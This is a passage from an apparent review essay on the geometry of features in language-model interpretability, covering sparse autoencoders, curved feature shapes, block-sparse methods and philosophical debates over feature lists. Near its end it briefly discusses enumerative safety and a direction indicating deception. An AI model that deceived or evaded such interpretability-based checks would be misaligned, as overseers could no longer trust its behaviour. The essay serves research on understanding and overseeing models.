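A reader could collect everything about code from a list of entries with good descriptions, but could not tell from the list that the vectors for code lean in a common direction. The toy networks show that this is not guaranteed. The common direction could be useful to the network. Suppose a thousand code entries each have a vector with a component of 0.6 along one shared direction and the rest in a direction of their own. If any one of them is active at strength 1, a reading along the shared direction gives 0.6. If the thousand vectors were perpendicular, a direction that treated them all equally would give only 0.03. A later layer could therefore use the shared direction to detect code in one step, without reading each entry.

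Li and colleagues did not test whether Gemma does this. They conclude only that groups of entries can be interpretable in their own right, and that it is unclear whether the right scale of analysis is the entry, the group or some larger unit. The lobes are a real regularity in the vectors that the list of entries leaves out, so they support the descriptive claim about relations, but not yet the causal claim.

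Researchers have begun to test groups by intervention, though with neurons instead of dictionary entries. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions and divides the resulting network into communities. The researchers then switch off a community on new prompts to see whether the predictions change, and test whether a community is sufficient for a prediction within a range of layers. The method can show that a group of neurons matters, but it leaves many prompts unexplained, and it groups neurons by their effects, not by angle. Testing a lobe's geometry would require changing the direction its entries share while leaving the rest of each entry unchanged, then checking whether later layers still process the text as code.

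## How a dictionary of directions splits up a curved feature

The lobes in Gemma's dictionary are groups of thousands of entries on broadly similar subjects. Entries in a much smaller group can be more closely related because they all describe one curved feature, as the weekday entries in GPT-2 do. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues at Goodfire worked out the ways a sparse autoencoder can divide such a feature among its entries, then examined which of these occur in trained autoencoders.

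### Sums of points on curved shapes

They model an activation as a sum of points on several shapes:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

The sum includes only the few concepts present in the input. Each concept has its own shape, mᵢ is a position on that shape, and fᵢ maps that position to a vector in activation space. For "It was 90 degrees on Tuesday", one term could be a point on a temperature curve and another a point on the weekday circle. If every shape is a ray starting at zero, each position is just a strength, and the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

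Each shape has an intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to give a position on it, and an embedding dimension, k, the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 2, and a helix has 1 and 3. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a working assumption so that they can define their terms exactly, but they do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

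### Three ways to cover a circle

Suppose a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular entries can rebuild any point on it if their strengths can be negative. For example, the point at 120° needs strengths of −0.5 and 0.87. Using the same two entries for the whole circle is called compact capture. A standard autoencoder can't use negative strengths, so it needs four entries, one for each end of each axis.

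Alternatively, seven entries 51° apart can each cover one arc, with one active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering. A point halfway between two entries has an error of 0.43.

The third way, dilution, combines the first two. Suppose there are twelve entries 30° apart, and the three nearest to a point are active. The point at 90° is the sum of the entries at 60°, 90° and 120°, each at a strength of 0.37. At 120°, the entry at 150° replaces the one at 60°. Three entries are active where two would be enough, and no small group covers the whole circle.

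| | Entries for the circle | Active at one point | Pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | 2 (signed) | 2 | Always active together |
| Shattering | 7 | 1 | Never active together |
| Dilution | 12 | 3 | 24 pairs sometimes together, 42 never |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which each entry covers only a patch of the shape. Whether tiling is a fault depends on the feature. If the weekday circle consists of seven separate states, as experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest, seven narrow entries describe it exactly, and each has a clear meaning. The case against tiling is stronger for colors or temperatures, which have no natural dividing points.

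### When a small group of entries is enough

An autoencoder captures a shape at precision ε if there is a fixed group S* of at most k entries such that, for every point x on the shape,

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the entries in S*, Dᵢ is the vector of entry i, and zᵢ(x) is its strength. Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture follows from three conditions:

- The shape lies in a k-dimensional flat space, and k of the dictionary's entries span that space.
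- No two entries in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value, where μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The autoencoder rebuilds every point on the shape with an error of at most λ.

The precision is then at worst a constant multiple of λ. The k entries in the group can rebuild each point exactly. If the autoencoder also uses other entries, its reconstruction is still within λ of the point, so the differences between its strengths and those that rebuild the point exactly must decode to nearly zero. Because the entries are nearly perpendicular, this is possible only if the differences are small. The total strength of the entries outside the group is therefore at most a constant times λ/(1 − (2k − 1)μ), and dropping them changes the reconstruction little.

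For a circle, the condition on μ requires every pair of entries in the dictionary to be between 71° and 109° apart. Neighbors among the seven narrow entries have a cosine of 0.62, which makes them far too similar. Even the four half-axes fail, because opposite ends have a cosine of −1. The proof avoids the problem with opposite ends by replacing the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure that chooses entries one at a time and can give them negative strengths. The theorem therefore describes what a well-spaced dictionary could do with a better encoder, but it gives no reason to expect that ordinary training will lead to capture.

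### Tests on artificial shapes

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices, Möbius strips and line segments, and gave each a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 entries, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. To measure how well an autoencoder captured a shape, they kept only the few entries that best matched the shape's subspace and calculated how much of the shape's contribution remained.

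When very few entries could be active, unrelated shapes shared entries. With a moderate number, a small group of entries covered each shape, and with a large number, the groups became redundant. The capture score peaked at about four active entries, but the entries separated most clearly into one group per shape at 8 to 16. The second range is easier to explain because the shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so covering four of them takes 10 or 11 entries.

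### Temperatures, colors and years

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "Today it's 90 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The activations for temperatures formed a line, those for years formed a helix, and those for colors formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it. When the researchers steered from one average activation towards the next, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

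They trained five kinds of autoencoder on this layer, with about 33,000 or 66,000 entries. None captured the shapes compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added entries well beyond a shape's embedding dimension, as expected from dilution. Goodfire's summary of this work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes an entry at the cold end of the temperature line labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another at the hot end that covers extreme heat. For calendar years, some entries followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade.

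All the entries together still rebuilt the shapes, but looking at one entry at a time doesn't show that it belongs to a larger shape. The prompts may also exaggerate the dilution. Changing 39 degrees to 40 changes the digits as well as the temperature, so an entry for a digit can count as part of the temperature shape. The entries that vary with the last digit of a year could have been counted as part of the year shape for the same reason.

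### Grouping entries by when they are active

If a shape is spread over many entries, we have to find out which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries by angle, which worked for weekdays because neighboring entries formed a chain around the circle. But angle is generally a poor guide, since the two perpendicular axes that capture a circle have a cosine of 0, like two unrelated entries. Among the seven narrow entries, those on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of −0.90.

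Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each entry a value sᵢ of 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and assigns each pattern of activity a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how entries i and j are related once the states of all the others are known. It is positive if they tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent. Two entries that are active together only because each tends to be active with a third will therefore have a coupling near zero, although their phi coefficient would be high. The researchers grouped entries by the size of the coupling and ignored its sign, because entries that exclude each other can be patches of the same shape.

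They compared five measures of similarity on nine entries, three each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity did not. But a simpler measure, the probability that one entry is active given that another is, also worked well, so the test doesn't show that exclusion adds much. Exclusion is hard to detect between rare entries. If two entries are each active on one token in 1,000, they would coincide by chance only once in a million tokens.

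Applying the method to a whole dictionary revealed groups for temperature, color and political bias. It also revealed a scale nobody had been looking for, for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is encouraging, though the steering tests did not include that scale. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because entries that respond to several things blur the groups. Dilution, the pattern they found in practice, is also the hardest to untangle, because it mixes positive and negative couplings within one shape.

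### Why dictionaries differ between training runs

Paulo and Belrose found that most entries differ between dictionaries trained from different random starting values, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features are part of the reason. For example, axes at 0° and 90° describe a circle as well as axes at 20° and 110° do, so two runs could represent the same circle with different entries.

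In a comparison of different autoencoders for Llama, the vectors of the dictionary entries matched poorly, but the patterns of activation strengths for points on the same shape matched well. Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because any two autoencoders that reconstruct a circle accurately must both preserve it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a dictionary entry as reappearing in another run if that run's dictionary had an entry with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. These unstable entries differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time.

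This supports the idea that runs choose different entries within a shared region, but the region is much larger than a single circle or helix. By the researchers' measure, the unstable entries spread over about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space has. Rotated circles would not count as unstable in this test, because any direction in a plane is within 45° of one of the four half-axes, which gives a cosine of at least 0.71. Narrower tiles would be even closer. Features with three or more dimensions could fall below the threshold.

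The unstable entries also matter less. Most respond to surface details such as word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable entries barely affected GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many of these as stable ones. Some of the instability comes from the training method. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing how the autoencoder learns made dictionaries from different seeds considerably more alike.

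### Whether there is a canonical list

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). Sparse autoencoders seem to fail all three tests, because different seeds give different entries, small dictionaries miss information, and the entry for "Einstein" has smaller parts.

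This is a strong case against treating any one dictionary as the list of a model's features, but a canonical list could exist. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether one does, and they advise choosing whichever dictionary size suits the task. Many entries are still quite stable across the seeds in GPT-2 and across the dictionary sizes that Peng and colleagues compared.

If the curved-feature explanation is right, there could still be a canonical list of subspaces, even though the entries within each subspace are arbitrary. But such a list would not resolve every failure. An entry for "blue square" combines two concepts, so it would not belong to either concept's subspace.

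### How one shape could absorb a dictionary

Tiling may also limit what larger dictionaries can find. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many entries to assign to each feature. A feature that is a single direction needs only one entry, but a curved feature can use more and more, each lowering the loss slightly. If the curved feature is common, adding entries for it can lower the loss more than adding one for a rare feature.

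They assume that the ith most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a curved feature with n entries falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of N entries finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds five times as many features. In one simulation, a single common curved feature took up so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

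It is unclear whether this happens in practice. The researchers estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often entries are active in two Gemma dictionaries. But their formula gives a slope of −(1+α), and they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. Those slopes make α negative, which rules out the harmful case over the measured range. Their main counterargument is that real features vary in intensity. When they trained autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points varied in distance from zero, the loss stopped improving at about two entries per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Points on the weekday cone in GPT-2 also vary in distance from zero.

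By that rule, a circle of months should take about four entries, but Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 that respond to month names in Mistral. Some of them may represent something other than the month. Dense tiling would require entries almost identical to their neighbors, but Michaud and colleagues found few of these in Gemma dictionaries.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, found different evidence that shape matters. They analyzed 844 published autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma models. The geometry of a layer's activations helped predict how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew, even for layers left out of the fit. On artificial shapes, where they could vary dimension and curvature separately, the number of dimensions determined the rate of improvement, and curvature the error that remained in the largest dictionaries. However, they measured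 the activations of a whole layer, not the entries used for any one feature.

### Learning subspaces instead of directions

A more direct solution is to change the unit that the autoencoder learns. In a block-sparse featurizer, each unit is a block of b vectors that spans a small subspace. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested three versions. All of them rebuild an activation as

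x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

where D_g contains the vectors of block g and z_g is a list of b coordinates, which can be negative. Two of the versions keep only the blocks for which z_g is longest. A block is either active with all its coordinates or entirely inactive. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains why this matters: if the encoder could select coordinates separately, the block would break up into single directions again.

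The length of z_g gives the strength of the concept, and its direction gives the position on the shape. Rotating a block's vectors and coordinates together changes neither the length of z_g nor the block's contribution, so no single axis in the block has a meaning.

On artificial data made by adding shapes together, a single block recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. This test favors the method because the data follow its assumptions. Block dictionaries also described the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, in fewer bits. Much of the reduction comes from needing fewer bits to record which units are active. Specifying 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, while specifying 30 single entries out of 3,000 takes 239. When Fel and colleagues allowed each block 16 dimensions, the blocks used only two to four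 on average.

They also returned to InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which different neurons detect curves at different angles. One block covered every angle. As a curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution went once around a circle in one plane, twice around in a second and three times around in a third. The motion in the second plane explains why some neurons respond the same way to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°.

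Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks will not suit language, where features may be hierarchical or change over time, but there is some evidence that blocks can help. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar method on Mistral 7B, the average activations for the twelve months formed a complete ring within one group. Two groups supplied 67% of the activity on month names, compared with 28% from the twelve largest ordinary entries. On GPT-2, however, their method rebuilt activations less accurately than an ordinary autoencoder of the same size.

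An outside test by Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, gave more mixed results. They used 64 straight and 64 curved artificial features:

| Method | Recovery, independent features | Recovery, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, single entries | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, entries grouped afterwards | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

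Blocks were also fairly consistent across ten seeds. But some curved features still split between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts of the shape, and the features that split varied between runs. Changing the number of blocks did not help. Making overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were divided among several blocks.

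Block size is another problem. A three-dimensional block can hold three unrelated straight features, and some blocks did combine unrelated features in this way. When the researchers mixed one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, training failed to match the blocks to the right features under any of the four selection rules they tried. An ordinary autoencoder treats every feature as one-dimensional, and with a block-sparse one, someone still has to choose the number of dimensions.

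## What a list of features leaves out

An ordinary autoencoder lists single directions and a block-sparse one lists small subspaces, but both produce a list. What the list leaves out depends on whether the network uses the arrangement of its features, and on whether the data already determine that arrangement. The answers differ between the seven main cases:

| Arrangement | Measured from | Does the network use it? | Do the data fix it? |
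|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes in toy networks | Known feature vectors | Yes, the output depends on the angles | Partly; neighbors are random if features are independent |
| Circle of weekdays | Activations, and activations rebuilt from dictionary entries | It reads the day there, but nobody has shown that the order matters | Probably, as for months |
| Circle of months | The same, and word embeddings | It reads the month there, but adds on number circles | Yes in word embeddings, untested in language models |
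| Line and circles for numbers | Fit of a nine-term formula | Yes, neurons add vectors on the circles | Partly; the training task and optimizer also matter |
| Curve for character counts | Average activation for each count | Yes, attention heads compare it with the line width | Unknown |
| Simplices for categories | Vectors for the members | Untested | Random vectors give the same shape |
| Subject clusters in dictionaries | Angles and shared activity of entries | Untested | Unknown, but correlations in text could produce them |

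### Mendel's argument

Jake Mendel wrote the Apollo Research essay on feature geometry in June 2024, a few weeks after Engels and colleagues published the weekday circle. His argument runs as follows:

1. If you understand an activation space, you can tell someone else how to build a working equivalent, using only concepts that you understand.
2. An explanation based on superposition lists the features, describes each one in words, and says when each is active. It does not say where to put them, because any nearly perpendicular placement is supposed to do.
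3. Placement matters, as the calendar order of the weekdays shows.
4. The list is therefore incomplete.
5. Handing over the dictionary's vectors would supply the placement, but it would not be an explanation, because nobody understands that table of numbers. If it counted as one, so would the network's own weights.

Mendel assumes a far better list than anyone has, with a dictionary that rebuilds every activation perfectly and descriptions that are all both specific (the concept is present whenever the feature is active) and sensitive (the feature is active whenever the concept is present). On artificial data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variation. Anthropic used its model Claude to find passages about a given concept, then checked whether the matching dictionary entry was active on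 them. The entries did not fit their short descriptions perfectly, and several entries sometimes seemed to share a broad topic. Olah estimated in the same update that a dictionary of 13 million features was missing at least a hundred times that many, since Claude knows about individual coffee shops in San Francisco but the dictionary gets no more specific than some of the city's neighborhoods.

Better methods might fix all of this, but the argument is that even a perfect list of features would leave something out. A comment under the Apollo Research essay gives an example. At the start of a language model, each token has one fixed vector. A dictionary with an entry for every token can rebuild these vectors exactly, and each entry has an exact description, such as "the token is *January*". This list is complete and correct, but it leaves out the useful order in which training has placed the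 vectors.

### Whether a misplaced copy would work

One meaning of "working equivalent" is that the copy must work with the original network's later layers. Rotating the whole space would then break the copy, even though a rotation leaves the arrangement unchanged. That test is too strict, because the orientation is arbitrary. *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026) reports that dictionaries from separately trained Pythia models match once one space has been rotated onto the other, and that the rotation looks random. One measure of how far a rotation R is from no rotation is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of R and those of the identity matrix. For a random rotation in d dimensions, this is about √(2d), which is 32 for d = 512. Most of the measured distances were between 31.94 and 32.03.

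The more reasonable test lets someone fit new later layers to the copy. Whether placement matters then depends on what those layers have to do. They need only seven well-separated points to look up a day, which is the only established use of the weekday circle, but they need the points in the right order to add vectors on a circle, as Llama's neurons do with numbers.

The training experiment by Todd and colleagues comes closest to testing Mendel's faulty copy. Scrambling the values on the number circles made Llama much worse at month questions. Part of the drop may have occurred because the rest of the model had already learned to use the usual order, but the third step of the argument still holds for numbers. Mendel's own example, the weekdays, provides good evidence that the order exists but weak evidence that a copy without it would fail.

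He also appealed to UMAP, which, like t-SNE, draws high-dimensional points on a flat map. He argued that if descriptions explained everything, a map of the feature vectors would be a random mess, whereas people can explore such maps for hours. But a map also shows any order that the descriptions could have predicted. Someone who reads that one feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for Alcatraz could guess that their vectors are close together. The map would show that the list leaves something out only if it had order that nobody could work out from the descriptions.

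### What the list implies about placement

The list also records when each feature is active, and this may reveal more about placement than Mendel allowed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, joint activity was a better guide than angle to which entries belong together. A researcher on the weekday study reported the opposite in a comment on the Apollo Research essay: grouping entries by how often they were active together gave no interesting clusters, whereas grouping by angle found the circles. Different measures of joint activity could explain the disagreement. The weekday team used Jaccard similarity, the number of inputs on which both entries are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If each entry covers a different day, that score is close to zero for every pair of days, just as it is for unrelated entries. The Ising couplings used in the manifolds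 paper can also group entries that tend not to be active together.

For word embeddings, Karkada and colleagues derived the positions of words from how often they occur together. Someone with their theory and the full statistics could place the months on a circle without being told to. The arrangement of features can also depend on the number of dimensions, as it did for twelve features in a cycle in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. When features are independent, their activity doesn't indicate which should be neighbors, but this choice affects only which adversarial attacks succeed, not how well the network does its task.

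So the second step needs a qualification. Where the data determine the arrangement, a list with complete records of activity can imply it. But the builder also needs a rule for deriving the angles from the activity, and that rule concerns relations among features and isn't on the list.

### A table of correlations

Mendel considered a list that also gives the correlations between features, but he was unsure whether a large table of correlations counts as something a person can understand. Adam Scherlis objected in a comment on the essay that including the correlations was "giving the entire game away", because a full table of them is nearly equivalent to the vectors themselves.

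"Correlation" can refer to the Gram matrix or to a table showing how often features are active together. Only the Gram matrix reveals how the features are arranged geometrically, as the example of twelve features in a cycle demonstrates.

If the list includes the Gram matrix, it passes the rebuilding test, but only because it then contains every relation between every pair of features. Adding the matrix therefore means accepting Mendel's main point. This version of the list still supports a narrower claim, that vectors and inner products are enough to state what was missing, without any new kind of object. The matrix is also no easier to understand than the vectors. For the Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 entries in 2,304 dimensions, the vectors contain about 37 million numbers, while the matrix covers about 128 million distinct pairs.

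Scherlis also proposed a fairer statement of the superposition hypothesis than "any nearly perpendicular placement will do", in which the total interference that a feature receives matters, but not which features it comes from. For example, seven days spaced evenly on a circle can be arranged in 360 orders, not counting rotations and reflections. In every order, the squared cosines between any day and the other six add up to 2.5, so this version of the hypothesis treats all the orders as equally good. Language models use the calendar order. They also use it for the twelve months, which have about 20 million possible orders.

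Scherlis considered this version "pretty well falsified", and later work supports him. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that the unexpected overlaps between features in language models are not random and carry over to models with different architectures and training. This version still works well as a description of toy networks with independent features.

### One circle, one feature

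Another reply is to keep the list but allow features with more than one dimension. If the weekday circle is one two-dimensional feature, the list can have one item for the day of the week, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at 51° and so on. The builder can put this circle in any plane that is nearly perpendicular to the other features, and the copy will have the days in order. Engels and colleagues include such features in their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, and Olah also allows for them.

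This answers Mendel's objection by making the order part of the description of each item. The reply is convincing for numbers. If a few coordinates describe all the numbers from 0 to 99, a hundred separate features are unnecessary, and a coordinate, like a temperature, is not a relation among features. The reply is less convincing for weekdays, because the seven states that Gupta and colleagues found could just as well be seven features.

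The reply also implies that separate features should be nearly perpendicular once the list contains the right items. But dictionary entries for places in San Francisco point in similar directions, and so do many entries for code. One could enlarge the unit again by treating all the code entries as one feature, but that feature would probably span much of the activation space, and the hypothesis requires features with few dimensions.

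A better defense is to split the entries. Suppose again that each code entry lies partly along a shared direction and partly along its own. If the list has one item for code in general and one for each entry's own direction, all the items are perpendicular and the cluster disappears. Park and colleagues claimed to have found this pattern in hierarchies of concepts, although Golechha and colleagues obtained similar results from random data. Nobody has shown that the large clusters in Gemma's dictionary split this way. Even if they do, the list would need to record that the item for Python error messages is active only when the item for code is.

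Olah's account is less strict than the hypothesis of Engels and colleagues. He notes that features can add up properly without being nearly perpendicular, and that near-perpendicularity is only the simplest way to guarantee this. His account therefore allows clusters, but it also loses the prediction that the relations between features hold nothing further of interest.

Some relations between separate features are in a model's weights, not in its activation space. For example, Claude represents the character count and the line width as curves, and the weights of certain attention heads apply a twist that lets the model compare them. A list of features could describe both curves perfectly and still omit the twist.

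### Three possible successors

Mendel thought that three kinds of theory might fill the gap:

- **A patchwork.** Each circle, tetrahedron or cluster needs its own explanation, and the best one can do is classify them.
- **A supplement to superposition.** A general theory explains where features go, and a full description gives the dictionary first and the placement second.
- **A replacement.** A different theory explains the arrangements and also why sparse autoencoders work as well as they do.

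His closest example of a supplement was a tree of features, built by tracing how entries split as dictionaries grow, but he could not see how a tree would explain a circle. Joseph Bloom replied that a tree could still describe the whole dictionary, with circles as local exceptions. In a later review of the essay, Scherlis wrote that he had not yet heard of a better theory. The derivations from word statistics are now the best candidates for one. Storan and colleagues' theory covers both months and chords, but only in word embeddings and only for families of words with a symmetry.

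Mendel gave the replacement a substantial probability and supported it with a thought experiment about a space in which the distance between two sentences always matches their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. A clustering method would find both groups, but they would exist only because distance matches meaning. Sparse autoencoders might likewise succeed by finding clusters that some deeper structure produces.

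*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* develops a theory of roughly this kind. The theory can also explain why steering with a single entry often works badly. If concepts lie on curved shapes, steering this way pushes the activation off the shape. But the theory still treats activations as sums, so it extends superposition more than it replaces it. At present the evidence best fits the patchwork, supplemented by an explanation of the arrangements that come from word statistics.

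### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

The replies so far assume that a network's knowledge consists of features, whatever their shape. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned this assumption in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both are true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

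Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts that a dictionary of features could list. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of breeds, and a bigger dictionary does not settle which. A dictionary with one entry for every activation in the data would be perfectly accurate but explain nothing. He compares this to a character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges who gives every number its own unrelated name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system. The comparison fits Llama's arithmetic closely, because a hundred separate entries could name the numbers from 0 to 99 but omit the circles the model uses to add them.

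Smith's next objection is that a feature's meaning depends on its use. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so looking at the texts on which it is active would not explain it. In small Pythia models, Smith found dictionary entries that helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of them seemed to mean something more specific on the texts where they were most active, so a description based only on those texts would have missed their role in tracking number.

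Smith's most radical objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player might picture the board, but something must still use that picture to choose a move, and adding another picture only postpones the problem. At some point the system just behaves correctly, without representing the rule it follows. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move because it has searched 200 moves ahead, and its reasons may not be written down anywhere. Similarly, saying that a network recognizes Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how the feature recognizes Arabic. Smith suggests that the computation may come first and sometimes leave features behind as a residue.

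The chess example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of it language models have. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls its network many times, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights. His point about use has better support. It counts against arrangements as much as against lists, because a circle that no later layer uses is as much a residue as an unused direction. Smith later thought he had been too cautious in the essay and should have called the strong hypothesis wrong.

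When a commenter asked what could refute the hypothesis, he answered that a structure with a clear function that does not fit the model of single directions would, and gave the weekday circle as an example. He added that one could still defend the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer. The enlarged-unit reply broadens the term without making it vague, at least as Engels and colleagues state it, because their version requires separate features to be nearly perpendicular, and that can turn out to be false.

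### What a defender of directions can still claim

Smith accepts the weaker claim that many features are directions, and none of this undermines it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that such features are the basis of causal explanations of how language models write poems and answer simple questions. These explanations did not require a theory of how features are arranged.

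Directions are still useful when some features are multi-dimensional. Olah argues that someone who wants to detect or steer one chosen property can still look for a direction. A list of features can also describe a curve by including enough directions along it. This description is longer than "a circle" and obscures the rule that makes the circle useful, but it can still be accurate.

The defender has to give up the claim that any nearly perpendicular placement of features will do, and has no good grounds for claiming that a catalog of features can be complete. Completeness matters for enumerative safety, a proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. Smith distinguishes finding examples from giving guarantees. A direction that reliably indicates deception is useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. But the lack of such a direction in a catalog would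 show that a model cannot deceive only if every relevant ability had to appear as an entry that people can recognize.

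## Whether relations among features are more basic than the features

A full description of features includes their arrangement as well as a list of them, but this does not make the relations more basic than the features. In *Ontological Priority*, Chakravartty (2012) counts one thing as less basic than another, in a given respect, if the first depends on the second in that respect but the second does not depend on the first. For example, a population of birds is less basic than the birds because it consists of birds, while no bird consists of populations. Relations are therefore more basic than features only if the features depend on the relations and the relations do not depend on the features in the same way.

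The respect can be description, causal explanation or identity. Philosophers of science have argued about identity in particular, in the debate over structural realism.

### Structural realism and its forms

John Worrall's main example in 1989 was the theory of light. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in the ether, a solid medium filling all of space. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field, but Fresnel's equations reappeared in it unchanged. *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) describes how Worrall used this case to reconcile two arguments. One is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The other is that scientists have abandoned many successful theories and will probably abandon today's. If Fresnel was wrong about what light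 is but right about the relations in his equations, both arguments are partly right.

Sparse autoencoders offer a loose parallel. Some dictionary entries change between training runs, while the subspace they span stays much the same. An epistemic structural realist about features would trust the subspace and the angles, and suspend judgement about what the features are in themselves. But Worrall was concerned with things nobody can observe, whereas researchers who have a network on their own computers can read every weight and activation but lack an interpretation of them.

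James Ladyman's ontic version is a claim about what exists. It draws on quantum physics, in which two electrons in an atom can share all their properties, so that it is unclear what makes them two separate things. *Structural Realism* lists seven different claims that defenders of the ontic view have made. Three of them, together with the epistemic view, have fairly direct counterparts for features:

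| View | Defenders | Counterpart for features |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Worrall | We can know how features are arranged, but not what they are in themselves |
| Eliminative | French and Ladyman | There are no features, only an arrangement |
| Priority of relations | Saunders, Stachel | Features exist, but the arrangement makes each one the feature it is |
| Moderate | Esfeld and Lam | Features and relations depend on each other, and neither comes first |

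Relations are more basic than features only on the eliminative and priority views. On the moderate view, things exist and all their properties are relations to other things, but the things and the relations depend on each other equally.

It is unclear how many machine-learning researchers hold any of these views. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey by Yildiz Culcu, classified five papers. Three treated representations as constructs of the network's design and training, which Culcu calls structural idealism. One was eliminative, one was non-eliminative, and none was structural realist, which for Culcu means treating structures as existing in nature for science to discover. Five papers are too few to support a conclusion about the field. Even if 20% of papers in the field were structural realist, a random sample of five would contain none about a third of the time. Culcu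 also chose the papers partly because they could be understood without specialist knowledge, so the sample was not random, and no second person checked the classifications. The papers covered subjects such as explainable reinforcement learning, not the geometry of features.

### Three premises for putting relations first

The best argument for putting relations first combines three findings about trained networks. Each supports a different claim.

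Rotating activation space changes the coordinates of features but not the angles between them. Neuroscientists rely on this to compare two brains, which have no neurons in common. For each brain, they list the distances between its responses to different stimuli, then compare the lists. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that these distances leave out the roles of individual neurons. If researchers first transform the responses so that noise is equal in all directions, the distances capture the information available to any linear readout.

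This is a good reason to describe a network by its angles instead of its separate neurons, but not a reason to prefer angles to features. Rotating the activation and a feature's vector together also preserves their inner product, which is the feature's reading.

Angles can also change under harmless transformations. Rescaling one axis changed the angles in the triangle of French, dog and date. It would also change the angles between points on a circle, but not their order. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) propose comparing brains partly by topology, which concerns how points connect to their neighbors and ignores exact distances. If the most basic relations were those that stay the same under the most transformations, neighborhoods would be more basic than angles.

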